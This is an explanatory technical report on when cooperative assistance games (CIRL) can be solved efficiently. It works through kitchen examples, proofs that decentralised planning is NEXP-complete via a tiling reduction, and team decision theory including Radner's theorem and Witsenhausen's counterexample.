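# Which assumptions make assistance games computationally tractable

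## What is an assistance game, and what counts as solving one efficiently?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and learns more by watching what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version of the game, which researchers often call CIRL.

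They wanted to formally state the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people want when people tend to misstate it. In an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that the person acts efficiently and ignores the machine. That assumption leaves out teaching. Someone who makes coffee as fast as possible shows an onlooker little about where the spare coffee is, or what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate. In an assistance game, the human gets more reward when the assistant understands more, so the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, although the rules don't directly reward either.

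No polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem of planning for two agents with different information in general. The standard assistance game is far easier because of its assumptions about what each agent knows, so the game needs to be defined carefully.

### The game and its assumptions

The standard assistance game consists of:

- $S$, a set of world states;
- $\mathcal{A}_H$ and $\mathcal{A}_A$, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
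- $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the players take actions $a_H$ and $a_A$ in state $s$;
- $\Theta$, the possible values of the preference parameter $\theta$, which fixes the reward function;
- $R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta)$, the reward, which is the same for both players;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and the preference parameter;
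- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay.

The game starts with a draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from the prior, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. The human's policy maps the history of states and actions, together with $\theta$, to an action, while the assistant's policy uses only the history. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

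*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A human and an assistant cook with bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) but cannot tell the assistant which. At each step, each player prepares one unit of one ingredient or does nothing, so each has four actions. Both earn 1 if they end up with the right recipe and 0 otherwise. The state is how many units of each ingredient have been prepared, and $\Theta$ has two members, one for each recipe.

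Suppose also that the meal must be ready after two steps and that the two recipes are equally likely. Soup takes four units, so neither player can waste a move when making it. Suppose the human starts with bread for a sandwich and a tomato for soup, while the assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. After one step the assistant knows the recipe, and the pair can finish either meal in time, for an expected reward of 1. If the human instead starts the same way for both recipes, the only openings that keep both meals possible leave one bread and one meat on the counter. The assistant must then decide whether to add a tomato without knowing the recipe. Adding one ruins the sandwich, and not adding one leaves the soup one unit short, so the expected reward falls to 1/2. The human's first move in the better plan is an example of signalling, which means choosing an action partly for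 what it reveals.

The game rests on six assumptions, all of them present in the 2016 definition.

1. Public state. Both players see the whole world state at every step. In the kitchen, nobody prepares food behind a screen.
2. Visible actions. Each player sees exactly what the other just did.
3. Static preference. Chance draws $\theta$ once and it never changes. The human does not go off soup halfway through.
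4. One private fact. The human knows $\theta$ and the assistant does not; neither knows anything else that the other lacks. This largely follows from the first three, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues lean on it directly when they explain why their game is easier than the general case.
5. Common prior. Both players know $P_0$, along with the rest of the model, and each can count on the other knowing it.
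6. Prior agreement. The players can settle on a pair of policies before the human sees $\theta$, and each then carries out its half. This makes the opening tomato mean "soup" to both cooks. It also asks for a human who never slips, and Malik and colleagues object that people are often not like that.

### Three tasks under one name

"Solving" an assistance game can mean several things, and a result about one of them may say little about the others.

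One task is to compute an optimal policy pair, the human policy and assistant policy that together have the highest value. This task assumes that the solver has the full description of the game and can dictate both players' behaviour. In the two-step kitchen, an optimal pair has a value of 1.

Another is to compute a best response, the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. Suppose a human always opens with meat, then adds bread for a sandwich or a tomato for soup. No assistant can get more than 1/2 with this human, because the opening doesn't reveal which dish the human wants. A best response can therefore be part of a poor pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result. Inverse reinforcement learning is a best response to a human who demonstrates a task as an expert working alone would, but the two policies are generally not an optimal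 pair.

The players must still learn a good pair of policies through repeated play, with nobody dictating both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an optimal pair is not the same as a solution of the game, because real players have to coordinate on one. The kitchen has this problem because there is a second optimal plan, in which the human opens with meat for a sandwich and a tomato for soup, while the assistant opens with bread. If the human follows this plan and the assistant follows the first, both open with meat whenever the meal is a sandwich, and two units of meat fit neither recipe.

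Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study this third task in a simplified game of many rounds. In each round the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and replies, and both receive the reward. The preference may differ from round to round, which relaxes assumption 3. They judge the players by assistance regret, which is how far the total reward falls short of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. They also separate a computational difficulty from a coordination difficulty. The computational difficulty is that the number of policy pairs grows exponentially with the number of preferences and human actions. With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ pairs, or 4,096 for two recipes and four actions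 each. The coordination difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power, since each player has to learn a policy that fits the other's.

### Planning models, from full to divided knowledge

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of the first two tasks by comparing them with three standard planning models. In each successive model, the decision-makers know less.

If the human and the robot can both see the recipe and a single planner controls them both, their task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the planner observes the state, chooses an action, and receives a reward, and the next state is drawn according to known probabilities. The past does not matter once the planner knows the current state, so a policy only needs to specify what to do in each state at each step.

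Now suppose the assistant cannot see the recipe and the planner controls only the assistant. Malik and colleagues describe a human who chooses ingredients by looking only at the recipe and the tally so far, without considering the assistant's plans. The planner can treat such a human as part of the environment, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent cannot see the full state but receives observations that bear on it. The agent acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, and revises it by Bayes' rule. If the human picks at random among the units that the recipe calls for, the probability that they pick bread first is 2/3 under "sandwich" and 1/4 under "soup". If the assistant initially considers the two recipes equally likely, seeing the human pick bread raises its belief in a sandwich to $\frac{2/3}{2/3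 + 1/4} = 8/11$, or about 73 per cent.

In the final case, both cooks plan and a screen separates their counters, so each may get observations that the other does not. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define this model, the decentralised POMDP or Dec-POMDP, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. It has one state, one shared reward and a table giving the probability of each pair of observations. Each agent's policy depends only on its own observation history. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, and an MDP is a POMDP in which the observation always identifies the state. Bernstein and colleagues also define the Dec-MDP, a Dec-POMDP in which the two agents' combined observations always identify the state.

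The standard assistance game is a Dec-POMDP whose hidden state is the world state together with $\theta$. More specifically, it is a Dec-MDP, because the human's observations alone determine that state.

### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. It uses yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem becomes whether, for a given model and threshold $K$, there is a policy with expected reward of at least $K$. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

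An algorithm is efficient here, in the usual sense, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the problems that such an algorithm can answer. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given the right hint. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is quick. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

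PSPACE contains what an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, since a machine can try every hint in turn and reuse the same memory each time. EXP allows exponential time, $2^{n^k}$ steps for input size $n$ and some constant $k$. NEXP stands to EXP as NP stands to P: its "yes" answers are checkable in exponential time, with a hint that may itself be exponentially long. The classes are nested,

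$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP} \subseteq \mathrm{NEXP}.$$

Theorists compare two problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would yield one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

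Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP, which contains EXP. An NEXP-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture. Nobody has proved that neighbouring classes in the chain differ, though most theorists believe they do. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would show that P equals PSPACE, and therefore NP too. That would astonish theorists, but nobody has proved it impossible. Bernstein and colleagues note that if EXP and NEXP differ, their decentralised problems need more than exponential time in the worst case.

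AI systems changed part of this picture in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. "NP-hard" therefore cannot be used as shorthand for "takes exponential time". The new algorithm does not carry over to all of NP, though. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. A month later Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow judges in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP remains open, and the theorem that P differs from EXP still stands.

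All these classes describe the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P differs from NP, practical solvers could still handle the instances people care about. Likewise, planning problems that are hard in the worst case may still be solvable in practice.

### What the planning models cost

Whether an algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the input depends on how the input is written down. For some of their results, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, assume full tables, with one entry for every combination of state, action and next state. Bernstein and colleagues write out their models in the same way. If the kitchen tally counts each ingredient from 0 to 3, it has 64 states, and the transition table has $64 \times 16 \times 64 = 65{,}536$ entries. With twenty ingredients there would be about a trillion states, and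 an algorithm polynomial in the size of the table would be useless in practice. Shorter descriptions of the same process put the problem in other complexity classes. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, found that the difficulty ranges up to exponential space, depending on the representation and the type of policy.

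The horizon, the number of steps to plan for, needs a similar convention. A horizon of a million takes only twenty binary digits to write, but planning step by step takes a million rounds of calculation. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that computing an optimal policy is EXP-complete even for an MDP when the horizon is written in binary. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this by keeping the horizon below the number of states. The rest of this report uses a similar convention, with tables written out in full, every member of $\Theta$ listed, and a horizon polynomial in the size of those tables.

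Under that convention an MDP is easy. The planner starts at the last step and works backwards, using

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + V_{t+1}(s')\bigr],$$

where $V_t(s)$ is the most that the planner can expect to earn from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards. The work grows with the square of the number of states, times the number of actions, times the horizon. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, that the MDP problem is P-complete and the POMDP problem PSPACE-complete.

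The jump comes from the observations, because a POMDP policy must specify an action for every possible sequence of them, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. A planner can still explore the tree of sequences one branch at a time, erasing each branch before starting the next, so polynomial memory is enough. If the agent gets no observations, a policy is just a list of actions, which is quick to check, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version is only NP-complete. They also found that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent with polynomial time and memory at each step most likely cannot carry out an optimal POMDP policy.

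Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem becomes NEXP-complete with two agents, and it remains so for Dec-MDPs. The standard assistance game belongs to both families, so NEXP is an upper bound on its finite-horizon complexity. It is not a lower bound, because a special case can be much easier than the family it comes from.

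## Why is planning for two agents with different information so hard?

The number of policies open to an agent that sees only part of the world grows extremely fast with the horizon. Suppose two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations after each step. Before its first action an agent has seen nothing, so it has one possible history. It has two possible histories before its second action and four before its third. Over a horizon of $T$ steps it has

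$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{T-1} = 2^T - 1$$

decision points. It can take either action at each of them, which gives it $2^{2^T-1}$ deterministic policies. Random policies add nothing, because a random mixture of policy pairs never earns more than the best pair in the mixture.

With $T = 5$, each agent has 31 decision points and $2^{31}$ policies, or about 2.1 billion. There are $2^{62}$ pairs of policies, about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, and a sixth step raises that to about $8.5 \times 10^{37}$. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes how an exact algorithm performed on a problem with the same number of actions and observations, in which two agents share a communication channel. The algorithm builds long policies out of short ones and drops any policy that a mixture of others can match, whatever the state and whatever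 the partner does. At four steps it kept only 300 of the 32,768 policies for each agent, but it then ran out of memory.

### One planner can split the problem up

A single agent with two actions and two observations also has 2.1 billion policies at $T = 5$, yet POMDP planning needs only polynomial memory, so the number of policies alone does not explain the hardness. Memory stays polynomial because a single agent can update its belief about how likely each state is as it acts. Given that belief, its best continuation does not depend on what it would have done after some other history, so it can solve each branch separately and keep only the resulting value.

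Two planners cannot do this, as a one-step version of the channel problem shows. The channel carries one message at a time. Suppose each agent has a message waiting with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and both earn 1 if exactly one message goes out. A planner who could see both queues would pick one agent with a message and succeed with probability 0.96. But each agent sees only its own queue. If Bob sends whenever he has a message, Alice should hold hers back, since Bob will succeed with probability 0.8 and her sending would work only in the 0.2 of cases where he has nothing. If Bob always waits, Alice should send. So whether an agent with a message should send it depends on the other agent's plan. The best plan makes one agent the only sender and earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.32 if both send whenever they can.

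These dependencies spread over many steps. Alice's best action after a given history depends on what Bob would do after each history he might have had by then. Bob's choices depend in turn on what Alice would do after every history of hers that he cannot rule out, including ones she knows did not happen. Her belief has to cover Bob's remaining plans as well as the state of the world, and those plans are doubly exponential in number. Seuken and Zilberstein wrote in 2005 that nobody had found a compact belief state for this setting.

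Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can solve every instance of the planning problem for two agents with different information in polynomial time. They showed that the problem is NEXP-complete. The easy half of the proof puts the problem in NEXP, and the hard half shows that every problem in NEXP reduces to it.

### Why the problem is in NEXP

The hint for checking a "yes" answer is a pair of policies, written as two tables with one row for each history. The horizon is shorter than the number of states, so the tables are at most exponentially long. For every pair of observation sequences the agents could receive, the checker computes the probability of each state and the expected reward. It then adds up the expected rewards and compares the total with the threshold $K$. There are exponentially many pairs, and the whole calculation takes exponential time.

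This half of the proof needs the limit on the horizon. If the horizon were a million steps, written in binary, each table would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ rows, far more than exponential in the length of the input. Bernstein and colleagues left the exact complexity for arbitrary horizons open. With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every instance, because POMDPs are already undecidable under several standard criteria.

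Planning for a POMDP stays within polynomial memory by exploring one branch at a time and erasing it afterwards. This method does not work for two agents with different information, because each row of Alice's table has to work alongside many rows of Bob's, and the checker has to use the same row every time.

### Turning a tiling puzzle into a planning problem

To prove hardness, Bernstein and colleagues start from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle gives a board of $n \times n$ squares, a set of tile types, a list $H$ of the pairs of types that may stand side by side, and a list $V$ of the pairs that may stand one above the other. The corner square $(0,0)$ must hold tile-0. The task is to decide whether the board can be filled without breaking any of these rules. The difficulty comes from writing $n$ in binary. About twenty binary digits are enough to specify a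 board a million squares on each side, so a solution can be exponentially longer than the description of the puzzle.

On a two-by-two board with white and black tiles, where white is tile-0, a chequerboard solves the puzzle if neighbouring tiles must differ both horizontally and vertically. If the only vertical pair allowed is instead white above white, no solution exists. Each row still needs one black tile, but that tile would have a neighbour above or below it, which breaks the vertical rule.

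In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a game in which the agents never write out the full tiling. Each agent sees its own randomly chosen square and names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. They lose 1 if they name different tiles for the same square, if their tiles break a rule for neighbouring squares, or if the corner gets the wrong tile. Otherwise they get 0.

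If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can agree on it in advance and never lose. How long they would need to find it does not matter, because the planning question only asks whether a good enough pair of policies exists. If the puzzle has no solution, every pair of policies fails for some pair of squares. Each agent's policy amounts to a complete tiling. To pass the check on equal squares, both agents must use the same tiling, and to pass the remaining checks, that tiling must obey the rules. On the impossible two-by-two board, the agents do best by filling both rows with white and then black. They lose only when chance gives one particular agent the upper black square and the other the lower one. This happens in one case in sixteen, so their expected reward is $-1/16$.

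In the game, the right tile for one square depends on what the partner would name for the neighboring squares, which depends in turn on their neighbors, and so on across the board.

### Why the process must forget the squares

A valid reduction must produce a planning problem only polynomially larger than the puzzle. A state that recorded both squares would have $n^4$ possible values, or about $10^{24}$ for the million-by-million board, while the puzzle can be written in a few lines. The game therefore reveals each randomly chosen square one binary digit at a time, and the state keeps each digit only briefly. The agents can still use the whole location, because a policy may depend on everything the agent has observed.

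The state does keep a running comparison of the two locations. They are equal if no digit differs. Checking whether the second square is immediately to the right of the first is like carrying when adding 1. Reading from the least significant digit, the first square's horizontal coordinate must have a 1 where the second's has a 0 for as long as the carry lasts, then a 0 where the second's has a 1, and the remaining digits must be equal. The vertical coordinates must match throughout. A small automaton, with a number of states polynomial in the number of digits, can do all these comparisons at once.

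The agents must not see the comparison before they name their tiles. If they knew that their squares were side by side, they could name any pair that $H$ permits, without needing a tiling. The 2000 proof hides the comparison from both agents. A Dec-POMDP allows this, but a Dec-MDP does not, because its two agents' observations together must identify the whole state. The two-agent Dec-MDP therefore remained an open case in 2000, when Bernstein and colleagues knew only that it was PSPACE-hard and in NEXP.

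### How the echo catches cheating

In 2002 Bernstein and colleagues settled the open case by making the comparison after the agents have named their tiles. By then the state no longer contains the squares, so the agents have to supply them again, and the game needs a way to ensure that they do so truthfully. The game has five phases.

1. Select. For each agent, chance picks one position in the binary address of its square and the digit that will stand there. The state keeps this digit and shows it only to the other agent.
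2. Generate. Chance draws the remaining digits and sends each agent its own address, digit by digit. The state keeps none of them apart from the two it has already selected.
3. Query. Each agent names a tile for its square, and sees only its own choice.
4. Echo. Each agent repeats its address digit by digit while the state updates the comparison, which both agents can now see. An agent that misreports its selected digit costs the pair 1.
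5. Test. The pair loses 1 if the tiles break a rule that applies to the two echoed squares.

Bernstein and colleagues trace one run on a four-by-four board. Alice gets square $(1,1)$ and Bob gets $(2,1)$. Their binary addresses are 1010 and 0110, with the horizontal coordinate first and each coordinate's least significant digit first. The state has kept the third digit of Alice's address and the second digit of Bob's, both 1. Alice names tile-0 and Bob names tile-1. Both echo their addresses truthfully, and the comparison finds that Bob's square is immediately to the right of Alice's. They lose nothing because $H$ allows tile-1 to the right of tile-0. The run takes 12 steps, and a run on a board with $2^{20}$ squares on each side takes only 84.

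A pair of policies whose expected total reward is exactly 0 must echo truthfully every time. Lying could help an agent, since reporting a distant square could make it look as though no rule applied. But Alice does not know which of her digits the state has kept. Bob knows, but he can tell her only by distorting his own echo, which carries the same risk of a penalty. When either agent reports the first false digit, everything it has seen so far would look the same if this were the selected digit, so there is some chance that it is and that the lie is penalized. The game has no positive rewards to offset a penalty, so even a tiny chance of one pushes the expected total below 0.

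The check shows each agent one digit of its partner's address, so an agent can sometimes tell that their squares differ. In the run above, Alice sees a 1 in a position where her own address has a 0. She knows that Bob has a different square, so the check on equal squares can't catch her, and she could name a tile that does not fit the agreed tiling. Bernstein and colleagues therefore read the tiling only from what they call dangerous queries, in which the visible digit matches the agent's own. In a dangerous query the partner might have the same square, so both agents must answer from a single tiling. Neighbouring squares share a coordinate, so their addresses match in at least one digit. Any pair of neighbours can therefore be drawn with a dangerous query for both agents, and a tiling that broke a rule anywhere would sometimes bring them a penalty of 1.

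A pair of policies worth at least 0 thus exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, which makes planning for two-agent Dec-MDPs NEXP-hard.

### Pooled knowledge that nobody shares

The problem reaches its full difficulty with just two agents, and any larger fixed number leaves it in the same complexity class. More surprisingly, it remains as hard when the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, a property known as joint observability or joint full observability.

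Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate the property in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* with two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot sees its own coordinates but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail. The state consists of the two positions, so the robots together know all of it, but neither knows where the other is. If they could report their positions by radio at every step, at no cost, both would always know the state and a planner could treat the task as an MDP. Without the radio, each robot has to choose its moves using only its own observations. Allen and Zilberstein likewise warn in *Complexity of Decentralized Control* that no individual agent in a Dec-MDP can count on knowing the global state when it acts.

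Requiring that observations identify the state lowers the complexity of single-agent planning from PSPACE-complete to P-complete, but requiring this of two agents' combined observations doesn't lower the complexity class. Bernstein and colleagues' 2000 paper includes an argument that helps explain why. They take any two-agent Dec-POMDP and add a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action and affects nothing. The result is a Dec-MDP, because the combined observations now identify the state, but the original two agents' task is exactly as hard as before.

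The standard assistance game is also a Dec-MDP, so joint observability cannot be what makes it easier. It may be easier because only the human has private information, whereas in the tiling game each agent knows a square that the other does not. Goldman and Zilberstein also find that limiting how the agents' tasks interact yields classes of Dec-MDP with complexity as low as P.

### Settling for nearly the best

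The tiling proof by itself does not rule out that finding a pair of policies slightly worse than the best is easier than finding the best pair. When a puzzle has no solution but a tiling exists that breaks only one rule, the agents can follow that tiling and lose 1 with probability $1/n^4$. On a large board, this loss may be too small for an approximate answer to distinguish a solvable puzzle from an unsolvable one.

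Research on interactive proofs, a different branch of complexity theory, produces a much wider gap. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* studies a checker with limited time who questions two provers with unlimited computing power. The provers want the checker to accept a claim, and they cannot talk to each other. For every problem in NEXP, the checker can choose questions so that the provers' chance of success depends sharply on the true answer. If it is "yes", they can get the checker to accept with probability above $1 - 2^{-n}$, where $n$ is now the length of the input. If it is "no", they succeed with probability below $2^{-n}$, whatever they say. Even a rough estimate of the provers' best chance of success would therefore be enough to determine the answer.

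With only one prover, the checker can verify only the problems in PSPACE, so the step from one prover to two matches the step from one planner to two. Babai and colleagues attribute the difference to a lone prover's ability to adjust each answer to the earlier questions. A second prover lets the checker test whether the answers come from a table fixed in advance. Their theorem does not transfer directly to planning problems written out as full tables, because a checker with a hundred bits of memory has $2^{100}$ possible memory states, and the tables would have to list them all.

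*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) models multi-agent systems as multi-prover protocols and finds complexity bounds that approximation cannot lower. As Seuken and Zilberstein state the result, it is still NEXP-hard to find an ε-optimal history-dependent joint policy for a Dec-MDP, meaning a pair of policies whose value is within ε of the best possible and in which each agent may use everything it has observed.

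How much an error of fixed size matters depends on how large the rewards are. In the tiling game, every possible run has a probability of at least $1/(4n^4 (\log_2 n)^2)$. If the designer multiplies the penalty by $4n^4(\log_2 n)^2$, which is short enough to write down, the best value is 0 for a solvable puzzle and at most $-1$ for an unsolvable one. Estimating that value to within a third would then tell us whether the puzzle is solvable. So the tiling proof itself shows that the best value is hard to approximate, at least for absolute errors and large rewards. It is more difficult to prove this for errors that are small relative to the size of the rewards, and the wide gap in interactive proofs is more relevant there.

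Planners can still use methods that have no bound on how far their results fall short of the optimum. Seuken and Zilberstein review six of these, some of which limit the agents' memory or look for policies that neither agent can improve alone.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

No deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve every two-agent Dec-MDP. This theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't cover randomized algorithms. Babai and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that nobody had proved that NEXP differs from BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

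The claim that even exponential time is not enough depends on the conjecture that EXP differs from NEXP. The 2000 paper went further and said that exact algorithms would most likely need doubly exponential time. Seuken and Zilberstein present this as a consequence of the same conjecture, but it does not quite follow. Trying every pair of policies takes doubly exponential time, but the conjecture does not rule out an algorithm whose running time falls between exponential and doubly exponential.

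## What does team decision theory say about who knows what?

Economists and control engineers were studying groups of planners with different information, which they called teams, decades before computer scientists defined the Dec-POMDP. *Team Decision Theory*, by Mahajan and Yüksel, defines a team as a set of decision makers who share a goal and agree on a model of the system they act in. In a game, the players' goals may differ. An assistance game is a team in this sense, despite its name. Team theorists usually minimise a cost, whereas the previous sections maximised a reward, but the two are mathematically equivalent.

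The standard way to write down a team decision problem comes from the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen. First, all the uncertain quantities are drawn at random. Each decision maker then acts once, in a fixed order, knowing something about the draw and perhaps about earlier actions. A person who acts at ten steps counts as ten decision makers, because they may know different things at each step. The information structure specifies what each decision maker knows when they act.

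### Radner's static team

In a static team, no member's action affects what another member observes. Roy Radner studied this case in 1962, assuming that the cost is quadratic, the random variables are Gaussian (normally distributed), and each member observes a linear function of them. Control engineers call this combination linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG. Radner proved that the optimal rules are then linear, so each member multiplies their observation by a fixed number and perhaps adds a constant.

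Take two power stations that serve one grid. Demand differs from the forecast by $x$, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Station $i$ reads $y_i = x + v_i$, where the noise $v_i$ is independent and also has variance 1, and changes its output by $u_i$. The cost is

$$(x - u_1 - u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2.$$

Suppose station 2 uses the rule $u_2 = b\,y_2$. Given station 1's reading $y_1$, the expected values of $x$ and $y_2$ are both $y_1/2$, so station 1's best response is $u_1 = \frac{1-b}{4}\,y_1$, which is also linear. The two rules are best responses to each other when both stations multiply their readings by 1/5. The expected cost is then 0.6, compared with 1 if neither station does anything.

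So far this shows only that neither station can do better by changing its rule alone. Team theorists call such a set of rules person-by-person optimal, and game theorists would call it a Nash equilibrium. By Radner's theorem, if a static team's cost is convex and differentiable in the actions, any person-by-person optimal set of rules is also optimal for the team.

Mahajan and Yüksel sketch the proof. If the team moves gradually from its person-by-person optimal rules towards any other set, the cost initially changes at a rate equal to the sum of the rates that each member would cause by moving alone, because the cost is differentiable. Those rates are all zero, so the cost starts out flat, and because it is convex, it never falls below its starting value. No other rules, however complicated, can therefore do better, and 0.6 is the lowest cost the two stations can achieve.

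### Stuck at a plan that nobody can improve alone

Without these conditions the theorem can fail. The cost $3|u_1 - u_2| + |u_1 + u_2 - 2|$ is convex but has kinks. If both members choose 0, the cost is 2. Either member would raise it by moving alone, but moving together to 1 would lower it to 0.

The kitchen game from the first section has no convexity, because its actions are discrete. Suppose again that the human starts with meat for both recipes and reveals the dish only on the second move. No assistant can then get more than 1/2. An assistant that starts with bread and then does nothing reaches that value, since the pair makes every sandwich and no soup. The human cannot improve on this either, because soup takes four units and the assistant supplies only one. The pair is therefore person-by-person optimal, but the team optimum is 1. To reach it, the human has to start signalling and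 the assistant has to start responding to the signal at the same time. An algorithm that alternates between the two policies, improving one while holding the other fixed, would stop at 1/2.

### Who influences whom

A team is dynamic if one member's action affects what another member observes. In *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, Mahajan, Martins and colleagues classify information structures by comparing this influence with what the members know.

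- Classical: each decision maker knows everything that all the earlier ones knew. A single planner with a perfect memory fits this description.
- Partially nested, or quasi-classical: if one decision maker's action affects what another observes, the second knows everything that the first knew.
- Nonclassical: any other structure. Somebody influences what another member observes, and that member lacks some of what the first one knew.

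A static team counts as partially nested, because it contains no influence for the condition to apply to.

Yu-Chi Ho and K.-C. Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules remain optimal in LQG teams with partially nested information. Their proof turns the dynamic team into a static one. Suppose decision maker $k$ observes

$$y_k = C_k\,\xi + \sum_{i} D_{ik}\,u_i,$$

where $\xi$ is what chance drew, the sum runs over the members whose actions reach $k$, and $C_k$ and $D_{ik}$ are fixed matrices. By assumption $k$ knows whatever those members knew. The team also agreed on its rules in advance, so $k$ can work out each $u_i$ and subtract its effect. What remains is $C_k\,\xi$, which nobody's action can change, and Radner's theorem applies. The subtraction works only if the rules involve no randomness, but a team loses nothing by giving that up.

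In the power grid, suppose station 2 acts after station 1 and reads the remaining shortfall, $x - u_1 + v_2$. If station 2 also knows $y_1$, it can compute $u_1$, add it back and recover $x + v_2$, which is what it would have read in the static team. If station 2 does not know $y_1$, station 1 has a reason to exaggerate its adjustment to signal $y_1$ through the remaining shortfall.

Partial nestedness removes that reason, because an action can inform an observer only about what the actor knew, and the observer already knows it. *Stochastic Nestedness and the Belief Sharing Information Pattern* (Yüksel, 2009) connects this with convexity. When signalling is possible, an early action also affects the cost by changing the quality of someone's later estimate, so the total cost need not be convex. Without signalling, this effect disappears and the cost stays convex.

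Partial nestedness is sufficient but not necessary for linear rules to be optimal. Mahajan and Yüksel describe a team whose first member sees $x + w_1 + w_2$, while the second sees the first member's action and $x + w_1$, a less noisy version of the same reading. Partial nestedness fails because the second member does not know the first one's observation. Linear rules are still optimal because that observation would add nothing useful to what the second member already sees.

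### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much can go wrong without nestedness, in a problem with only two decisions. Two controllers try to bring a number to zero. The number starts at $x_0$, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and adds $u_1$, giving $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second sees only $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is standard normal noise, and subtracts $u_2$, leaving $x_2 = x_1 - u_2$. The cost is

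$$\mathbb{E}\left[k^2 u_1^2 + x_2^2\right].$$

The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second can act without penalty but has only noisy observations. Researchers usually test their methods at $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$.

If the second controller also knew $x_0$, the information would be nested and the problem trivial. The first controller could do nothing, the second could cancel $x_0$ without penalty, and the total cost would be 0. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) prove that the same holds for longer chains of controllers, provided that only effort and the final state are penalized.

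Without that knowledge, the cost is about 0.9615 if the first controller does nothing, and cancelling $x_0$ completely gives a cost of 1. The best linear rules barely improve on this, with a cost of 0.96. Two quite different rules achieve it, one in which the first controller removes about 4 per cent of $x_0$ and one in which it removes about 96 per cent. In a 2008 review of the problem, Ho points out that the linear solution is person-by-person optimal, meaning that if either controller keeps to its linear rule, the other's best response is also linear.

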